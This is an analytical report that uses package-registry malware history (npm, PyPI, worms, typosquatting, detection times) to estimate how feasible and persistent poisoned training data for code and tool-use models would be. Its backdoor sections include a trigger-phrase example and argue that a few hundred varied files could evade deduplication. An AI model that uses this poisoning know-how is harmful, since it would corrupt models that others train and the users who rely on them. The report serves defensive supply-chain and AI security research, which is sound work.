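# What the history of malware in package registries predicts about poisoned training data for code and tool use

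## Registries, code corpora and data poisoning

A package registry is a public service where developers install code published by others, such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. Anyone can publish on these two registries, and attackers have long used them to spread malware. *Backstabber's Knife Collection* (Ohm, Plate and colleagues, 2020) gathered 174 malicious packages from real attacks, the oldest from November 2015. Since then, researchers have counted such packages, measured how long they took to be removed, and studied how attackers trick developers into installing them.

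Language models that write code learn from large collections of source code, much of it copied from public repositories on GitHub, where anyone can post code. Someone could plant files there in the hope that a model trained on them will misbehave. There is no long record of such attempts, so package registries are an interesting stand-in. They are similarly open, and attackers have to get through several similar steps. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, already groups package managers, model hubs and dataset hubs as channels through which a compromised component can spread.

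Malicious packages and poisoned training data differ greatly in how quickly and directly they cause harm. A malicious package harms whoever runs it, often within seconds of installation. Poisoned training data has no effect until someone trains a model on it, and it then acts through what that model writes or does for its users, perhaps a year later.

### Publishing and installing a package

A package is a bundle of code with a name and a version number. Its maintainer usually keeps the source on a site such as GitHub, runs a build tool to turn it into an archive, and uploads the archive to the registry. A developer installs the package with one command, which downloads the archive, the other packages it needs (its dependencies), and the packages those need in turn. According to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026), installing an average npm package means implicitly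 trusting 79 third-party packages.

*Towards Measuring Supply Chain Attacks on Package Managers for Interpreted Languages* (Duan, Alrawi and colleagues, 2020) compared PyPI, npm and RubyGems, the registry for Ruby, and found little or no review of packages before publication. PyPI alone hosts nearly 640,000 packages, according to *CHASE* (2026).

Installing a package can also run its code. An npm package may declare scripts that run before, during or after installation, for instance to compile a component for the user's machine. Only 2.2% of packages declare any, but for years npm ran them automatically, with all the user's privileges, before the developer had used the package. GitHub, which owns npm, changed this in July 2026 with version 12, which runs a dependency's install scripts only if the developer has allowed them (GitHub, *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation*,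 2026). The same rule applies to packages that declare no script but contain a certain build file, which npm used to compile automatically (GitHub, *Upcoming breaking changes for npm v12*, published a month earlier).

Python packages come in two archive formats. The installer only unpacks a "wheel", but runs the package's build tool for a source distribution, according to the Python Packaging User Guide's *The Packaging Flow*. Many source distributions rely on a script named setup.py, which can execute arbitrary code during installation or even download, Cisco Talos warns in *The serpents tongue luring the python out of its den*. Blocking install scripts would not end the problem, because malicious code can also sit in the ordinary part of a package and run when a program imports it, or only under conditions that a test environment does not meet.

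### How malware gets in

A malicious package is one that somebody published or altered to harm whoever installs or runs it. It differs in intent from a vulnerable package, whose author made a mistake. Ohm and colleagues point out that the code of the two can look identical.

The simplest way to get malware into a registry is to publish a new package whose name imitates an existing one. In typosquatting, the attacker uses a slight misspelling of a popular package's name, so that developers who mistype the name install the malicious package. *Open Source, Open Threats?* (2025) describes a related attack, dependency confusion, that doesn't rely on typing errors. The attacker learns the name of a package that a company uses only internally and publishes a public package under that name, which the company's installer may then fetch instead.

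A hijacked package is a legitimate package that people already use, but with a malicious version published by an attacker. On July 11, 2026, a version of jscrambler appeared on npm with an install script that stole cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallet data and the configuration files of AI coding tools, according to SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026). Attackers get publishing rights by stealing a password or token, by breaking into the automated system that builds the package, or by asking the maintainer for them. The maintainer of event-stream, an npm package with about 1.5 million downloads a week, handed it over to a stranger who had offered to maintain it. Occasionally, maintainers sabotage their own packages. One altered their package to overwrite files with a heart emoji on computers in Russia and Belarus.

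The remaining route is through dependencies. An attacker publishes a package and gets a respectable project to depend on it, for example by offering the project a useful feature that needs it. Everyone who installs the project then also receives the attacker's code, even though the project's own code contains nothing malicious.

### From public repositories to a code corpus

A code corpus is a large collection of source code assembled to train models. Builders copy public repositories, filter the files, remove duplicates and train on what remains. In *UltraData-Code*, Tu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) document each stage of a recent example. They began with a list of about 192 million public GitHub repositories and downloaded them up to October 2025, keeping only a snapshot of each repository's main branch in its latest state, without its history.

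Screening for usable text left about 7.8 billion files from 85 million repositories. Cleaning rules then removed passwords and personal data and rejected files that looked machine-generated or had too few programming keywords. Tu and colleagues next removed near-duplicates. This usually means keeping one file from each group of almost identical files, but they kept about half of each group, favouring files from repositories with more stars (GitHub's equivalent of a "like"). That left 3.98 billion files. From these they selected about 400 billion tokens, or word fragments, of code rich in algorithms, and used a language model to turn some of the selected files into another 150 billion tokens of programming exercises.

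These corpora draw on repositories, not registry archives, so the history of registry malware is only a partial guide to what they contain. An attacker with a stolen npm token can publish a malicious version of a package without changing its GitHub repository, and a crawler of GitHub would then never collect that version. Malicious code that enters through the project's source would end up in both GitHub and npm.

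Models that operate software also need tool-use data, which consists of training examples in which a model calls tools. These examples include tool descriptions and recorded agent sessions. In *TOUCAN*, Xu, Meza Soria and colleagues (2025) define one example as a task plus a trajectory, the sequence of plans, tool calls, tool responses and final answer. They collected descriptions of about 2,800 servers from GitHub and Smithery, a public server registry. The servers were built on the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting models to outside tools. They discarded servers that were unreachable, required third-party credentials or returned errors, and used the remaining 495 to record 1.5 million trajectories. *ASTRA* (2026) and *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) also report gathering tool descriptions from open registries or marketplaces.

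### Data poisoning and backdoors

Data poisoning is planting material in training data so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes it from model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. In data poisoning, the victim trains the model using their own methods, and this is the case that the history of package registries can help explain.

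A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Suppose a training set holds 10,000 short programs that each print a greeting. In 9,950 of them the greeting is "Hello". An attacker contributes the other 50, which all open with the comment "project heron" and print "Good morning". If the poisoning works, a model trained on this set will write "Hello" in nearly every situation, but "Good morning" in any file that opens with "project heron". Ordinary tests would miss this, since testers have no reason to type those words. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) defines backdoors in agents the same way: the model follows one policy when the trigger is present in what it observes and its normal policy otherwise. Poisoning can also work without a trigger. The attacker could drop the comment and try to make "Good morning" more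 common everywhere, but someone would be more likely to notice.

The poisoning rate in this example, the poisoned samples as a share of the training set, is 0.5%. Adding 990,000 clean programs lowers the rate to 0.005% but leaves the number of poisoned samples at 50. A large corpus's size protects it only if the rate, rather than the number, determines whether a backdoor forms. Experiments in which a small number of poisoned samples sufficed suggest that the number matters instead.

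Not all malware in a corpus is poison. Public repositories hold plenty of malicious code written without language models in mind. Tereszkowski-Kaminski, Dash and Suarez-Tangil (2024), in *A Study of Malicious Source Code Reuse*, collected such code from GitHub and underground forums, and the documentation of Hugging Face's *The Stack v3*, a widely used corpus, warns that the data may contain some. Crawlers pick up these files by accident. The files may help a model write malware on request, but nobody has chosen a trigger for them or arranged for them to repeatedly teach the same behaviour. Deliberate poison need not resemble malware, and a trigger phrase such as "Good morning" would not set off a virus scanner. The amount of malware in a corpus is therefore a poor measure of the poison, because it includes files that nobody aimed at a model and excludes poison that looks harmless.

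### One item's way through each supply chain

Using the registry record as a guide raises two questions. The first is feasibility, meaning whether an attacker can get enough poison into the training data to change a model. The second is persistence, meaning how long the poison keeps acting. Fendley and colleagues use "persistence" more narrowly, for whether a planted behaviour survives further training and defences. Here it also covers how long the material stays available in sources and corpora. The answers to both questions depend on what happens to an item after its author uploads it.

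Publishing is very easy in either chain. An attacker on a registry must then get somebody to install the package, which is why attackers use lookalike names and hijackings. A corpus crawler collects repositories by the million, so the poisoner's main obstacle is filtering. If a poisoner uploads 1,000 nearly identical files, a corpus that keeps one file per group, as The Stack v3 does, would retain only one, while the rule of Tu and colleagues would let about 500 through deduplication. Registries also have attestations, which are signed, checkable statements of where and how a package was built, and GitHub crawls mostly lack a counterpart. An attestation proves a package's origin, but a harmful package can have a genuine origin.

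The undetected period is the time from upload to the first report or discovery. On a registry, it may end when someone finds a victim's leaked credentials or when an automated detector flags the package. Detectors are measured by their recall, the share of malicious items they catch, and their false-positive rate, the share of harmless items they wrongly flag. False positives make scanning a corpus laborious. A detector with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about four million of the 3.98 billion files that Tu and colleagues kept. Poisoned data also has no victims before training, which removes one of the usual ways of discovering an attack, so there is reason to expect longer undetected periods than on registries.

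Developers copy a package whenever they install it, so a malicious package can gain more victims every hour it stays up. Corpus builders copy at longer intervals, so whether they take a malicious file depends on when they copy. Suppose an attacker uploads a file at noon on Monday, someone reports it at noon on Thursday, and the host deletes it four hours later. A builder who copies the site on Wednesday gets the file, but one who copies it on Friday does not. A cooldown, a rule that nothing is accepted until it has been public for a set time, could help both developers and corpus builders. With a one-week cooldown, the Wednesday builder would not have taken the file either.

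The handling time runs from the first report to quarantine or removal, four hours in the example. Adding the undetected period gives the exposure time, here three days and four hours. PyPI (2025) handled 66% of the year's malware reports within four hours and 92% within a day, but these figures exclude the time before the first report. Removal also leaves residual copies on mirrors, in archives and in forks (other users' copies of the repository). Ohm and colleagues built their collection largely from such copies, since the registries had usually deleted the originals.

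For training data, removal at the source achieves still less. A repository that disappeared from GitHub in November 2025 could remain in the archive behind the datasets that Tu and colleagues published in October 2026. If their selection had picked one of its files, the language model might have rewritten it as an exercise, and a search for the original text would not find the rewritten version. Deleting the file from the corpus protects only models trained later on the corrected version. A model already trained on the file keeps whatever it learned, which can affect its users until the developers retrain it or the users switch to another model.

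## How much malware registries receive and how long it stays up

Research papers mostly measure the part of the exposure time before malware is detected, and they report it in months. PyPI's yearly statistics cover only the handling time, which they report in hours. Some of the apparent drop from months to hours over the years is real, but much of it comes from comparing two different intervals.

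### Before anyone reports a package

Ohm and colleagues identified 469 malicious packages from a vulnerability database, security advisories and research blogs, and could still obtain 174 of them. They took upload dates from Libraries.io, which tracks releases on the major registries, and disclosure dates from advisories and public incident reports. On average, packages were disclosed 209 days after upload. The median was 67 days, and some packages that went unnoticed for years raised the mean. The longest gap was 1,216 days. The shortest was minus one day, because one package bundled a copy of another package whose infection was already public.

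These figures probably overstate the undetected period. An advisory can come out well after the first private report, or even after the registry has removed the package. The sample also favours packages that stayed up longer, because Ohm and colleagues obtained most of their copies from mirrors and archives, and a package that disappears within hours may never reach one. For *OSS Malicious Package Analysis in the Wild*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2024) searched 23 mirrors for the malicious packages on their list. More than 60% were missing, and they gave quick removal as one likely cause.

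*An Empirical Study of Malicious Code In PyPI Ecosystem* (Guo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) worked from PyPI's download records. It timed 861 malicious packages from release to discovery, using discovery dates from an open vulnerability database. It found that 28% had gone undetected for more than two months, and one, pyscrapy, lasted five years. The median in Ohm and colleagues' sample was 67 days, so at least half of their packages went undisclosed for more than two months. Undetected periods therefore seem to have shortened between the two samples, but the comparison is rough because Ohm and colleagues drew 63% of their packages from npm, while Guo and colleagues looked only at PyPI.

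Guo and colleagues also measured a "residual period", from discovery to the last recorded download. It was longer than the time before discovery for 72% of the packages, and longer than two months for 40%. So people or machines often kept downloading these packages long after somebody had identified them as malware. The residual period differs from handling time because it ends with a download rather than removal.

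### After the report

PyPI processed more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025. It handled 92% of them within a day, and the slowest took four days. These times are counted from the first report, so a package that goes unnoticed for a year and is removed an hour after someone reports it counts as one hour.

PyPI has handled most malware reports within hours for as long as it has published handling times. Its *Inbound Malware Volume Report* (2023) analyses 1,303 email threads that reached its four administrators between March and August 2023. Excluding seven threads that took more than two weeks, most ended within about eight hours of the first message. In September the administrators moved to a shared help desk and responded to 80% of the first 31 reports within an hour, up from 68% in the last two weeks of the old system. PyPI's *Safety & Security Engineer*, a review of the following year,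 reports that over 90% of issues were resolved within a day, almost the same share as in 2025. There are no such figures for 2015 to 2019, when the packages in Ohm and colleagues' sample appeared.

Removing a package faster after it is reported also makes little difference if it went unnoticed for a long time. For a package that nobody notices for 67 days and that administrators remove eight hours after the first report, cutting those eight hours to four would shorten the exposure time by 0.25%.

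The same 2024 review has the best evidence that the undetected period has shrunk too. For each report since January 2024 that led to a removal, PyPI charted the time from the project's creation to the report and from the report to the removal. The total fell over the year from "months-and-days to hours-and-minutes". The chart leaves out nights and weekends, when nobody was on duty, which mainly makes the time from report to removal look shorter. A backlog may also explain part of the fall. PyPI introduced a web form and an interface for automated reports in February 2024, and people who start scanning a registry more closely will first find malware that has been there for a while, then have only recent uploads left to report.

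Discovery also depends on very few people. Of the 76 reporters that PyPI counted, three had each filed more than 200 reports. If they stopped looking, malware could stay up much longer without PyPI's handling time getting worse.

### Whether registries remove what people report

The 2020 study comparing PyPI, npm and RubyGems also included a scan of all three registries, more than 1.3 million packages in total. The researchers looked for suspicious names and authors, searched the source code for risky operations, and ran the packages in isolated containers to record what they did. After checking the suspicious packages by hand, they reported 339 that nobody had previously identified as malicious. PyPI removed all 7 reported to it, npm removed 19 of 41, and RubyGems removed 252 of 291.

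npm was still investigating some cases when the researchers wrote, so its low figure does not necessarily mean that it knowingly left malware online. One of the remaining packages sent details of the user's system to its author's website, and npm had no policy for distinguishing tracking users from stealing their data.

PyPI has kept up its record since. In a three-month trial in 2024, Guo, Liu and colleagues reported 219 malicious packages, and PyPI removed them all (*Cutting the Gordian Knot*, 2026). This study has the same lead author as the 2023 PyPI study. Both teams checked each package by hand before reporting it, so PyPI may well be slower to act on vaguer reports. The large malware datasets can't show whether it is. Zhou and colleagues, for example, treat a package as malicious only if the registry has removed it, so the removal rate in their data is 100% by definition.

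### Yearly counts and the flood of 2025

The number of malicious packages varies greatly from year to year. According to the 2023 report, PyPI removed 38 projects in 2017, 137 in 2018, 65 in 2019, about 500 in 2020, about 27,000 in 2021 and about 12,000 in 2022. These totals include spam. Most of the 2021 removals were cases of dependency confusion, so a single technique that is easy to automate can evidently multiply the total fiftyfold.

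In May 2026, Twinkle (2026), an AI agent that works for the security researcher Matt Suiche, downloaded the npm and PyPI records of OSV, an open database of security advisories. A keyword search classed about 214,000 npm records and 12,000 PyPI records as malicious packages. In 2021 alone, PyPI removed more than twice as many projects as the search found for PyPI, so OSV either omits many removals or counts far fewer of them as malware.

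The largest counts come from Sonatype, which sells software for blocking malicious packages. Its *Open Source Malware Index Q3 2025* lists 34,319 new malicious packages for July to September 2025. The *Open Source Malware Index Q4 2025* lists 394,877 for the next three months, 99.8% of them on npm. That is nearly twice as many npm packages as Twinkle found in the whole of OSV. The number dropped to 21,764 in the first quarter of 2026 (Sonatype, 2026).

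Sonatype attributes the surge largely to a single automated campaign. It describes one, IndonesianFoods, that published a new package every seven seconds and produced more than 100,000, which would take about eight days at that pace. The campaign exploited the TEA protocol, which rewards open-source developers with cryptocurrency tokens. A package made to collect tokens clutters the registry but need not harm anyone who installs it, so many of these may not be malicious in the sense used for this report's other figures.

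The campaign still dominates the statistics for the year. ITPro's *The open source ecosystem is booming thanks to AI* gives Sonatype's total for 2025 as 454,648, so the last quarter accounts for 87% of it. Sonatype's running total rose from 1.233 million in January 2026 (Sonatype, 2026) to 1,346,867 in April, an increase of about 114,000, although the company had identified only 21,764 new packages that quarter. Presumably it added older packages or changed how it counts. These totals are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many separate attacks there were, or whether attacks are becoming more common.

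### Malicious packages as a share of uploads

A share of uploads would be more useful than a total, but the published shares differ widely. In *One Detector Fits All*, Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues (2025) collected the 91,949 releases, from 38,567 packages, that appeared on PyPI over 37 days in spring 2025. Their detector caught 92 malicious releases, about 2.5 a day or 0.1% of the total. Guo, Liu and colleagues found their 219 malicious packages among 8,249 new ones, or 2.7%.

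The daily numbers, however, are almost the same. Over three months, 219 packages come to about 2.4 a day. The shares differ because Montaruli and colleagues counted every release, including routine updates to established projects, while Guo, Liu and colleagues counted only new packages.

Both teams counted only some of the known malware. Guo, Liu and colleagues left out any package already in two public databases. Montaruli and colleagues set their detector to wrongly flag at most 0.1% of harmless releases, and at that setting it missed more than half of the 216 releases they knew to be malicious. Counting all 216 gives 5.8 a day. PyPI's 2,000 reports in 2025 average about 5.5 a day, although several people may have reported the same package.

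The trial's count of 8,249 new packages also looks too low. It amounts to about 90 a day, while PyPI gained more than 130,000 projects in 2025, or about 356 a day. The trial ran from March to June, and two campaigns on PyPI in March and June 2024 each led to about 500 reports. The detector flagged only 233 packages in total, so the sample probably missed most of the packages in those campaigns.

PyPI's own number of new projects allows a fairer comparison:

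| Malicious packages or releases | Compared with | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 92 that the detector caught in 37 days of 2025 | 91,949 releases | 0.10% |
| All 216 known from the same 37 days | 91,949 releases | 0.23% |
| All 216 known from the same 37 days | about 13,200 new projects, at PyPI's average rate for 2025 | 1.6% |
| 219 not yet in public databases, three months of 2024 | 8,249 new packages | 2.7% |

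The third row assumes that almost every malicious release belonged to a different new project, so 1.6% is somewhat high. Still, roughly one in a hundred new PyPI projects is malicious, compared with one in several hundred releases.

The ratio of malware reports to new projects may be falling. *PSF Security Engineer Update (PyCon US 2026)* (Larson, 2026) gives more than 900 new projects a day and more than 2,800 malware reports since the previous year's conference. That is about 0.9 reports for every 100 new projects, compared with 1.5 in 2025. Attackers may account for a smaller share of the fast-growing registry, or the people who look for malware may not be keeping up with the growth.

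The share of malware among the packages on a registry at a given moment should be much smaller than these figures, because a registry removes the malware it learns about and keeps nearly everything else. The 2020 scan found 7 unreported malicious packages among 186,785 on PyPI, or 0.004%. A corpus builder who takes a snapshot of a registry likewise gets whatever is online that day.

### What attackers publish

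Most malicious packages are built to steal data. In Ohm and colleagues' sample, 55% mainly tried to send data to the attacker, typically access keys, registry tokens or command histories. Another 34% were droppers, small programs that download a larger one from the attacker's server. Montaruli and colleagues grouped the packages they caught by shared code and found 22 campaigns, 14 of which spread software for stealing passwords, browser cookies or cryptocurrency wallets. In the 2020 study, about three quarters of the packages that stole data collected only low-value data such as usernames and IP addresses.

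A malicious package's published code does not always reveal its purpose. Of the packages that Guo, Liu and colleagues found in 2024, 188 executed system commands and only 14 visibly stole information, but such commands can download a second program that does the stealing. Advisory texts are even less informative. Only 482 of the malicious npm records, or 0.2%, mention wallet theft. Twinkle calls it the dominant threat on npm on that basis, but most of the other records matched none of the search terms for specific behaviour.

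Malicious packages have most often run their code at installation. In Ohm and colleagues' sample, 56% did so. The share rises to about 71% without the packages from RubyGems, which offers no comparable way to run code at installation. Guo, Xu and colleagues found a share of 69% on PyPI in 2023, and in the 2024 trial it was 94%.

Montaruli and colleagues found a different pattern a year later. Only 38% of the packages they caught had malicious code in the installation script setup.py, and 41% had it in ordinary source files. They suggest that attackers are moving away from setup.py because security tools watch it. The two teams used different detectors, though, so each may have found more of what its detector was good at recognising.

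Malicious code is usually short and easy to produce. Guo, Xu and colleagues found fewer than 115 malicious lines in every PyPI package they examined, and in 43% of the malicious files, over 90% of the lines were malicious. Attackers add just enough standard configuration for the registry to accept the package. In Ohm and colleagues' sample, 61% of the packages imitated the name of an existing one to attract victims, and half of these imitations were at most one keystroke away from the original.

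Attackers also often reuse code. Ohm and colleagues grouped 157 of their 174 packages into 21 clusters whose members shared code or depended on one another. The largest cluster had 36 packages. The attacker uploaded 11 of them within 15 minutes in July 2017 and the other 25 within half an hour two weeks later. Guo, Liu and colleagues extracted the malicious code from 8,543 packages and found 2,283 distinct snippets. Zhou and colleagues sorted 6,320 packages into 116 groups of similar code, but they clustered numerical summaries of the code, which may have merged some separate attacks.

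A campaign usually continues after the registry removes a package. The attacker publishes a changed version, and 99% of the re-releases that Zhou and colleagues examined had a new name. Most releases were downloaded at most once, which Zhou and colleagues attribute to quick removal. Publishing many copies makes sense if each is likely to fail. Four fifths of the campaigns based on similar code ended within days. Campaigns that hid the malware in a dependency were rarer and tended to last longer, and some ran for years.

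### What a model could learn from registry malware

A model would probably learn very little from this kind of code by accident, partly because deduplication would remove most of the copies. If the 36 packages in Ohm and colleagues' largest cluster were in public repositories with nearly identical files, a corpus would keep between 1 and 18 copies of each file, depending on its deduplication rule.

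The surviving files would often lack the most harmful part. A dropper contains instructions to download and run a second program, but not that program itself. A model trained on droppers might become slightly more likely to write code that downloads and runs something. It might even reproduce the attacker's address, though the server there may well be gone by then. Ohm and colleagues note that they might no longer be able to obtain the second program for the droppers in their own collection.

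Registry malware also has no trigger that would work on a model. The closest it comes to a backdoor is a package that checks a condition before acting, as 41% did in Ohm and colleagues' sample. The conditions, such as the operating system or the balance of a cryptocurrency wallet, are facts about the victim's computer, not text that would appear in a model's input.

Registry attackers change the name and mostly leave the code alone. Somebody who wanted to poison a model would instead have to make the files look different enough to get past deduplication while teaching the model the same thing in all of them. There is little sign that registry attackers have practised this. Guo, Xu and colleagues found only 18 packages whose malicious behaviour developed from one version to the next, and in one of them the attacker had just shortened the code from 26 lines to 17. However, a language model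 could do the rewriting cheaply, so the lack of practice is not much of an obstacle.

The ability to publish in bulk does carry over to poisoning training data. Attackers have repeatedly uploaded dozens of packages in an hour, and in one 2025 campaign they uploaded more than 100,000. If a few hundred suitable files were enough to poison a model, uploading them would be easy by comparison.

### Malware that nobody has found

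These studies can count only malware that somebody has discovered. This affects the durations as well as the totals, because a package that is still undetected has no end date. Ohm and colleagues last updated their collection in January 2020. A package from November 2019 could appear in it only if somebody had found it within about two months, so the most recent packages look as if they were caught quickly. No study could have reported pyscrapy's five-year undetected period before it ended.

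What researchers know about attackers' behaviour also depends on what detectors catch, and detectors find the kinds of malware their makers had in mind. Packages that run malicious code during installation may be common in the data partly because installation scripts are an obvious place to look. Even Montaruli and colleagues' 216 known malicious releases come from two public databases and their own detector's alerts, and they had to treat everything else as harmless.

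How much malware goes unreported seems to depend on how hard people have looked for it. Before the 2020 scan, people had reported 230 malicious packages on npm, 67 on PyPI and 15 on RubyGems. The scan found 41 more on npm, 7 more on PyPI and 291 more on RubyGems, which raised the known total on RubyGems twentyfold. RubyGems had looked the safest of the three mainly because few people had searched it.

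The lists of different security companies also have little in common. Zhou and colleagues found that about 80% of the malicious packages they collected appeared in only one source. Biologists use this kind of overlap to estimate how many fish live in a lake. They catch some fish, mark and release them, then make a second catch. The fewer marked fish they find in it, the more fish the lake is likely to hold. Two of the largest lists in Zhou and colleagues' data, from Phylum and Tianwen, contain 7,311 and 3,201 packages and share 539. If both lists were random samples of all malicious packages, there would be about 7,311 × 3,201 / 539 ≈ 43,000 in total, more than four times as many as the two lists contain together.

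The estimate of 43,000 is probably too high for the kinds of malware that the two companies look for, because their catches are not random. When one company gets a package removed, the other may never see it, and the companies may concentrate on different registries. Both effects reduce the overlap between their catches and inflate the estimate. But the estimate also leaves out any malware that neither company would recognise.

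## Incident reports: fast hijackings, slow campaigns and poisoned repositories

Individual cases vary widely around the averages. PyPI quarantined one hijacked package after two and a half hours, but another malicious package stayed up for more than three and a half years. Much of the difference comes from how many people were running the code.

### Hijackings that lasted hours

In March 2026, attackers published malicious versions of two established PyPI packages: litellm, which programs use to call language models from different companies, and telnyx, which connects programs to a telephone service. According to PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), the attackers could publish them because a compromise involving Trivy, a security scanner, had exposed an access token. The malware stole credentials as soon as someone installed either package.

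| | litellm | telnyx |
|---|---|---|
| Undetected period | 1 h 19 min | 1 h 45 min |
| Handling time | 1 h 12 min | 1 h 57 min |
| Exposure time (PyPI's rounding) | 2 h 32 min | 3 h 42 min |

Handling took up about half of the exposure time in both cases, so halving the handling time for litellm would have shortened its exposure by about a quarter. Faster handling would make little difference for packages that go unnoticed for months.

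The malicious litellm versions had more than 119,000 downloads, or about 780 a minute. The package normally gets about 1,700 installs a minute. From these rates, PyPI estimates that 40–50% of installs fetched the newest version instead of one the developer had fixed in advance. A cooldown of even one day before installing new releases would have protected these users.

The automatic installs that spread the malware also led to its discovery. Callum McMahon of FutureSearch was testing a code editor plugin that installed litellm as an indirect dependency. His computer ran out of memory shortly after Python started, according to the security company Snyk. FutureSearch opened a public GitHub issue about it at 11:48 UTC on March 24. About an hour later, the attackers used the maintainer's hijacked account to close the issue while bots flooded it with comments. By then, people were already discussing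 it on the forum Hacker News. PyPI received 13 user reports in total.

That is about one report for every 9,000 downloads. If the same ratio held for a package with ten downloads a day, the first report would come after about two and a half years. The ratio depends on how noticeable the malware's effects are, and a version of the litellm malware that used less memory would probably have gone undetected for longer. But popularity clearly helps detection, since every installation gives somebody a chance to notice a problem.

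The telnyx quarantine depended less on ordinary users. PyPI gives extra weight to reports from a group of trusted reporters, and their reports triggered the quarantine automatically. Even so, the first report came 26 minutes later than for litellm, and the time from that report to quarantine was 45 minutes longer.

### Worms that spread through stolen credentials

A worm is malware that spreads by itself. On a package registry, it can do this by stealing the credentials that developers use to publish. When someone installs an infected package, the worm searches their computer for access tokens. If it finds a package maintainer's token, it publishes infected versions of that maintainer's packages. Some of the people who install those are maintainers too, so the process repeats.

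The best-known examples on npm are the Shai-Hulud worms, which first made headlines in September 2025. A later campaign of the same kind, ChainDrop, began on August 4, 2026, when attackers took over the GitHub account of a maintainer of keyv, a popular data-storage library. *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that the worm stole npm and GitHub tokens and cloud service credentials, and used the tokens to reach other maintainers' packages.

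The headline gives 400 packages and the article more than 430. Both figures date from the day after the attack began, when the worm was still spreading, so they are minimums. The number of packages is also a poor measure of the damage. Keyv has about 127 million downloads a week, or roughly 550 million a month. Three other packages, cacheable, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, together have about 1.15 billion a month. These four account for about 85% of the two billion monthly installs across all the affected packages.

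The two billion installs are the packages' normal monthly traffic, not a count of infections, and most would have gone to clean versions. The litellm attack, for example, led to 119,000 malicious downloads of a package that people install 15 to 20 million times a week.

Worms spread quickly and tend to be discovered quickly because attackers usually start with a popular package to reach as many developers as possible, and many people watch popular packages. By August 5, Microsoft and the security companies Aikido and Wiz had published analyses of ChainDrop.

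ChainDrop began when the attackers added malicious files to the main branch of the project on GitHub, then released a new version from it. GitHub's build system signed the release, so it carried a valid attestation. Anyone who crawled the repository for a code corpus before the maintainers cleaned it would have copied the malicious files.

Another worm from August 2026 also came with a valid attestation. According to Endor Labs' *Trojanized @7nohe/openapi-react-query-codegen Adds PyPI to a Self-Replicating npm Worm*, it could republish itself on npm, RubyGems and PyPI. Such a worm can reach code in several programming languages without its author attacking each registry separately.

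### Malware that stayed for years

In March 2021, someone uploaded a package called fabrice to PyPI. The name imitated fabric, a popular library for running commands on remote servers, and the package stole credentials for Amazon's cloud service, AWS. The security company Socket discovered it in November 2024, after about 44 months and more than 37,000 downloads.

The MALFEX campaign on npm lasted almost as long. *Long-Running NPM Malware Campaign Accumulates 40,000 Downloads* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers had published eight malicious packages since August 2023. The campaign had been running for about 38 months when the report came out in October 2026. Individual packages may have been online for much less time, because the attackers need not have published all eight at the start.

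Fabrice and the MALFEX campaign lasted much longer than the litellm attack, but their download counts were not very different. At an even download rate, the malicious litellm versions would have had about 62,000 downloads before the first report, more than either fabrice or the whole MALFEX campaign collected in over three years. MALFEX averaged about 35 downloads a day, and litellm would have matched its total of 40,000 in under an hour.

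Detection therefore seems to depend more on how often people run a package than on how long it has been public, although there are only three cases and downloads are an imperfect measure of use. Mirrors and security scanners download packages automatically, and they probably account for a larger share of downloads for an obscure package than for a popular one. This strengthens the contrast, because fewer people could have noticed fabrice or the MALFEX packages than if every download had been by a user.

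Attackers can also keep a package inconspicuous by limiting where it acts. In mid-2026, attackers published malicious versions of two packages from Joyfill, which makes software for digital forms. OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider Caused Dozens of npm, Go, PHP Compromises* (2026) reports that the malware checked the computer's name and did nothing on several common kinds of automated build server. The malicious versions were also beta releases, which normally get only two to four downloads each, so almost none of Joyfill's many users would have installed them.

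A crawler copies a repository that nobody has run in years as readily as one with a million users, so a corpus builder doesn't get the protection that comes from popularity unless they filter by stars or some other sign of use. If obscure malicious code can survive for years on a registry, where people install at least some of it, it could plausibly last even longer in an abandoned repository.

### The low cost of publishing in bulk

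An attacker who can't get into a popular package can publish large numbers of obscure ones instead. This takes only some accounts and a script, whereas a worm has to find new victims to grow. The IndonesianFoods spam campaign on npm is an extreme case. Infosecurity Magazine reported 44,000 packages in November 2025, while Sonatype reported more than 100,000. Even the smaller number is about a hundred times the early count for ChainDrop.

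Attackers have worked on a similar scale on GitHub. In November 2026, they used 4,837 hijacked accounts to open pull requests in 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. A pull request is a proposed change that reaches the main branch only if someone with permission accepts it. A crawler that copies just the main branch, as Tu and colleagues' did, would not collect pull requests that were not accepted.

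Floods like these are easy to recognise as a group because the attackers put so little work into each item. A poisoner who needs only a few hundred files could spend more time on each one and make them far more varied.

### PolinRider and the poisoning of repositories

PolinRider, a campaign that researchers link to North Korea, is the most relevant of these cases to training data. Most of its malware is in ordinary GitHub repositories, the same kind of source that corpus builders crawl. The attackers were trying to steal credentials and cryptocurrency, and there is no sign that they meant to affect language models.

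Many infections begin with a fake job offer. The "employer" sends a developer a programming test, and opening or running the project infects the developer's computer. The malware then uses the developer's GitHub access to add malicious code to their repositories. It often does this by rewriting an existing commit (a saved change to a project) while keeping the original author, message and date.

Some of the poisoned repositories are the applicants' test answers. OpenSourceMalware, which runs a database of reported malware, found 34 repositories containing copies of a project for a fictitious shoe shop, ShoeVista. Developers had completed the project as a job test and uploaded their work. According to OpenSourceMalware's *PolinRider DPRK Attack Expands Across GitHub* (2026), none of these accounts had any stars or forks, so hardly anyone but the owners would look at the repositories.

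The number of repositories known to have been infected grew quickly:

| Date in 2026 | Repositories found so far | Owners | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 8 | 675 | 352 | OpenSourceMalware |
| April 11 | 1,951 | 1,047 | OpenSourceMalware |
| July 9 | 4,367 | 2,152 | OpenSourceMalware |
| November | 7,609 | 2,330 | Apiiro |

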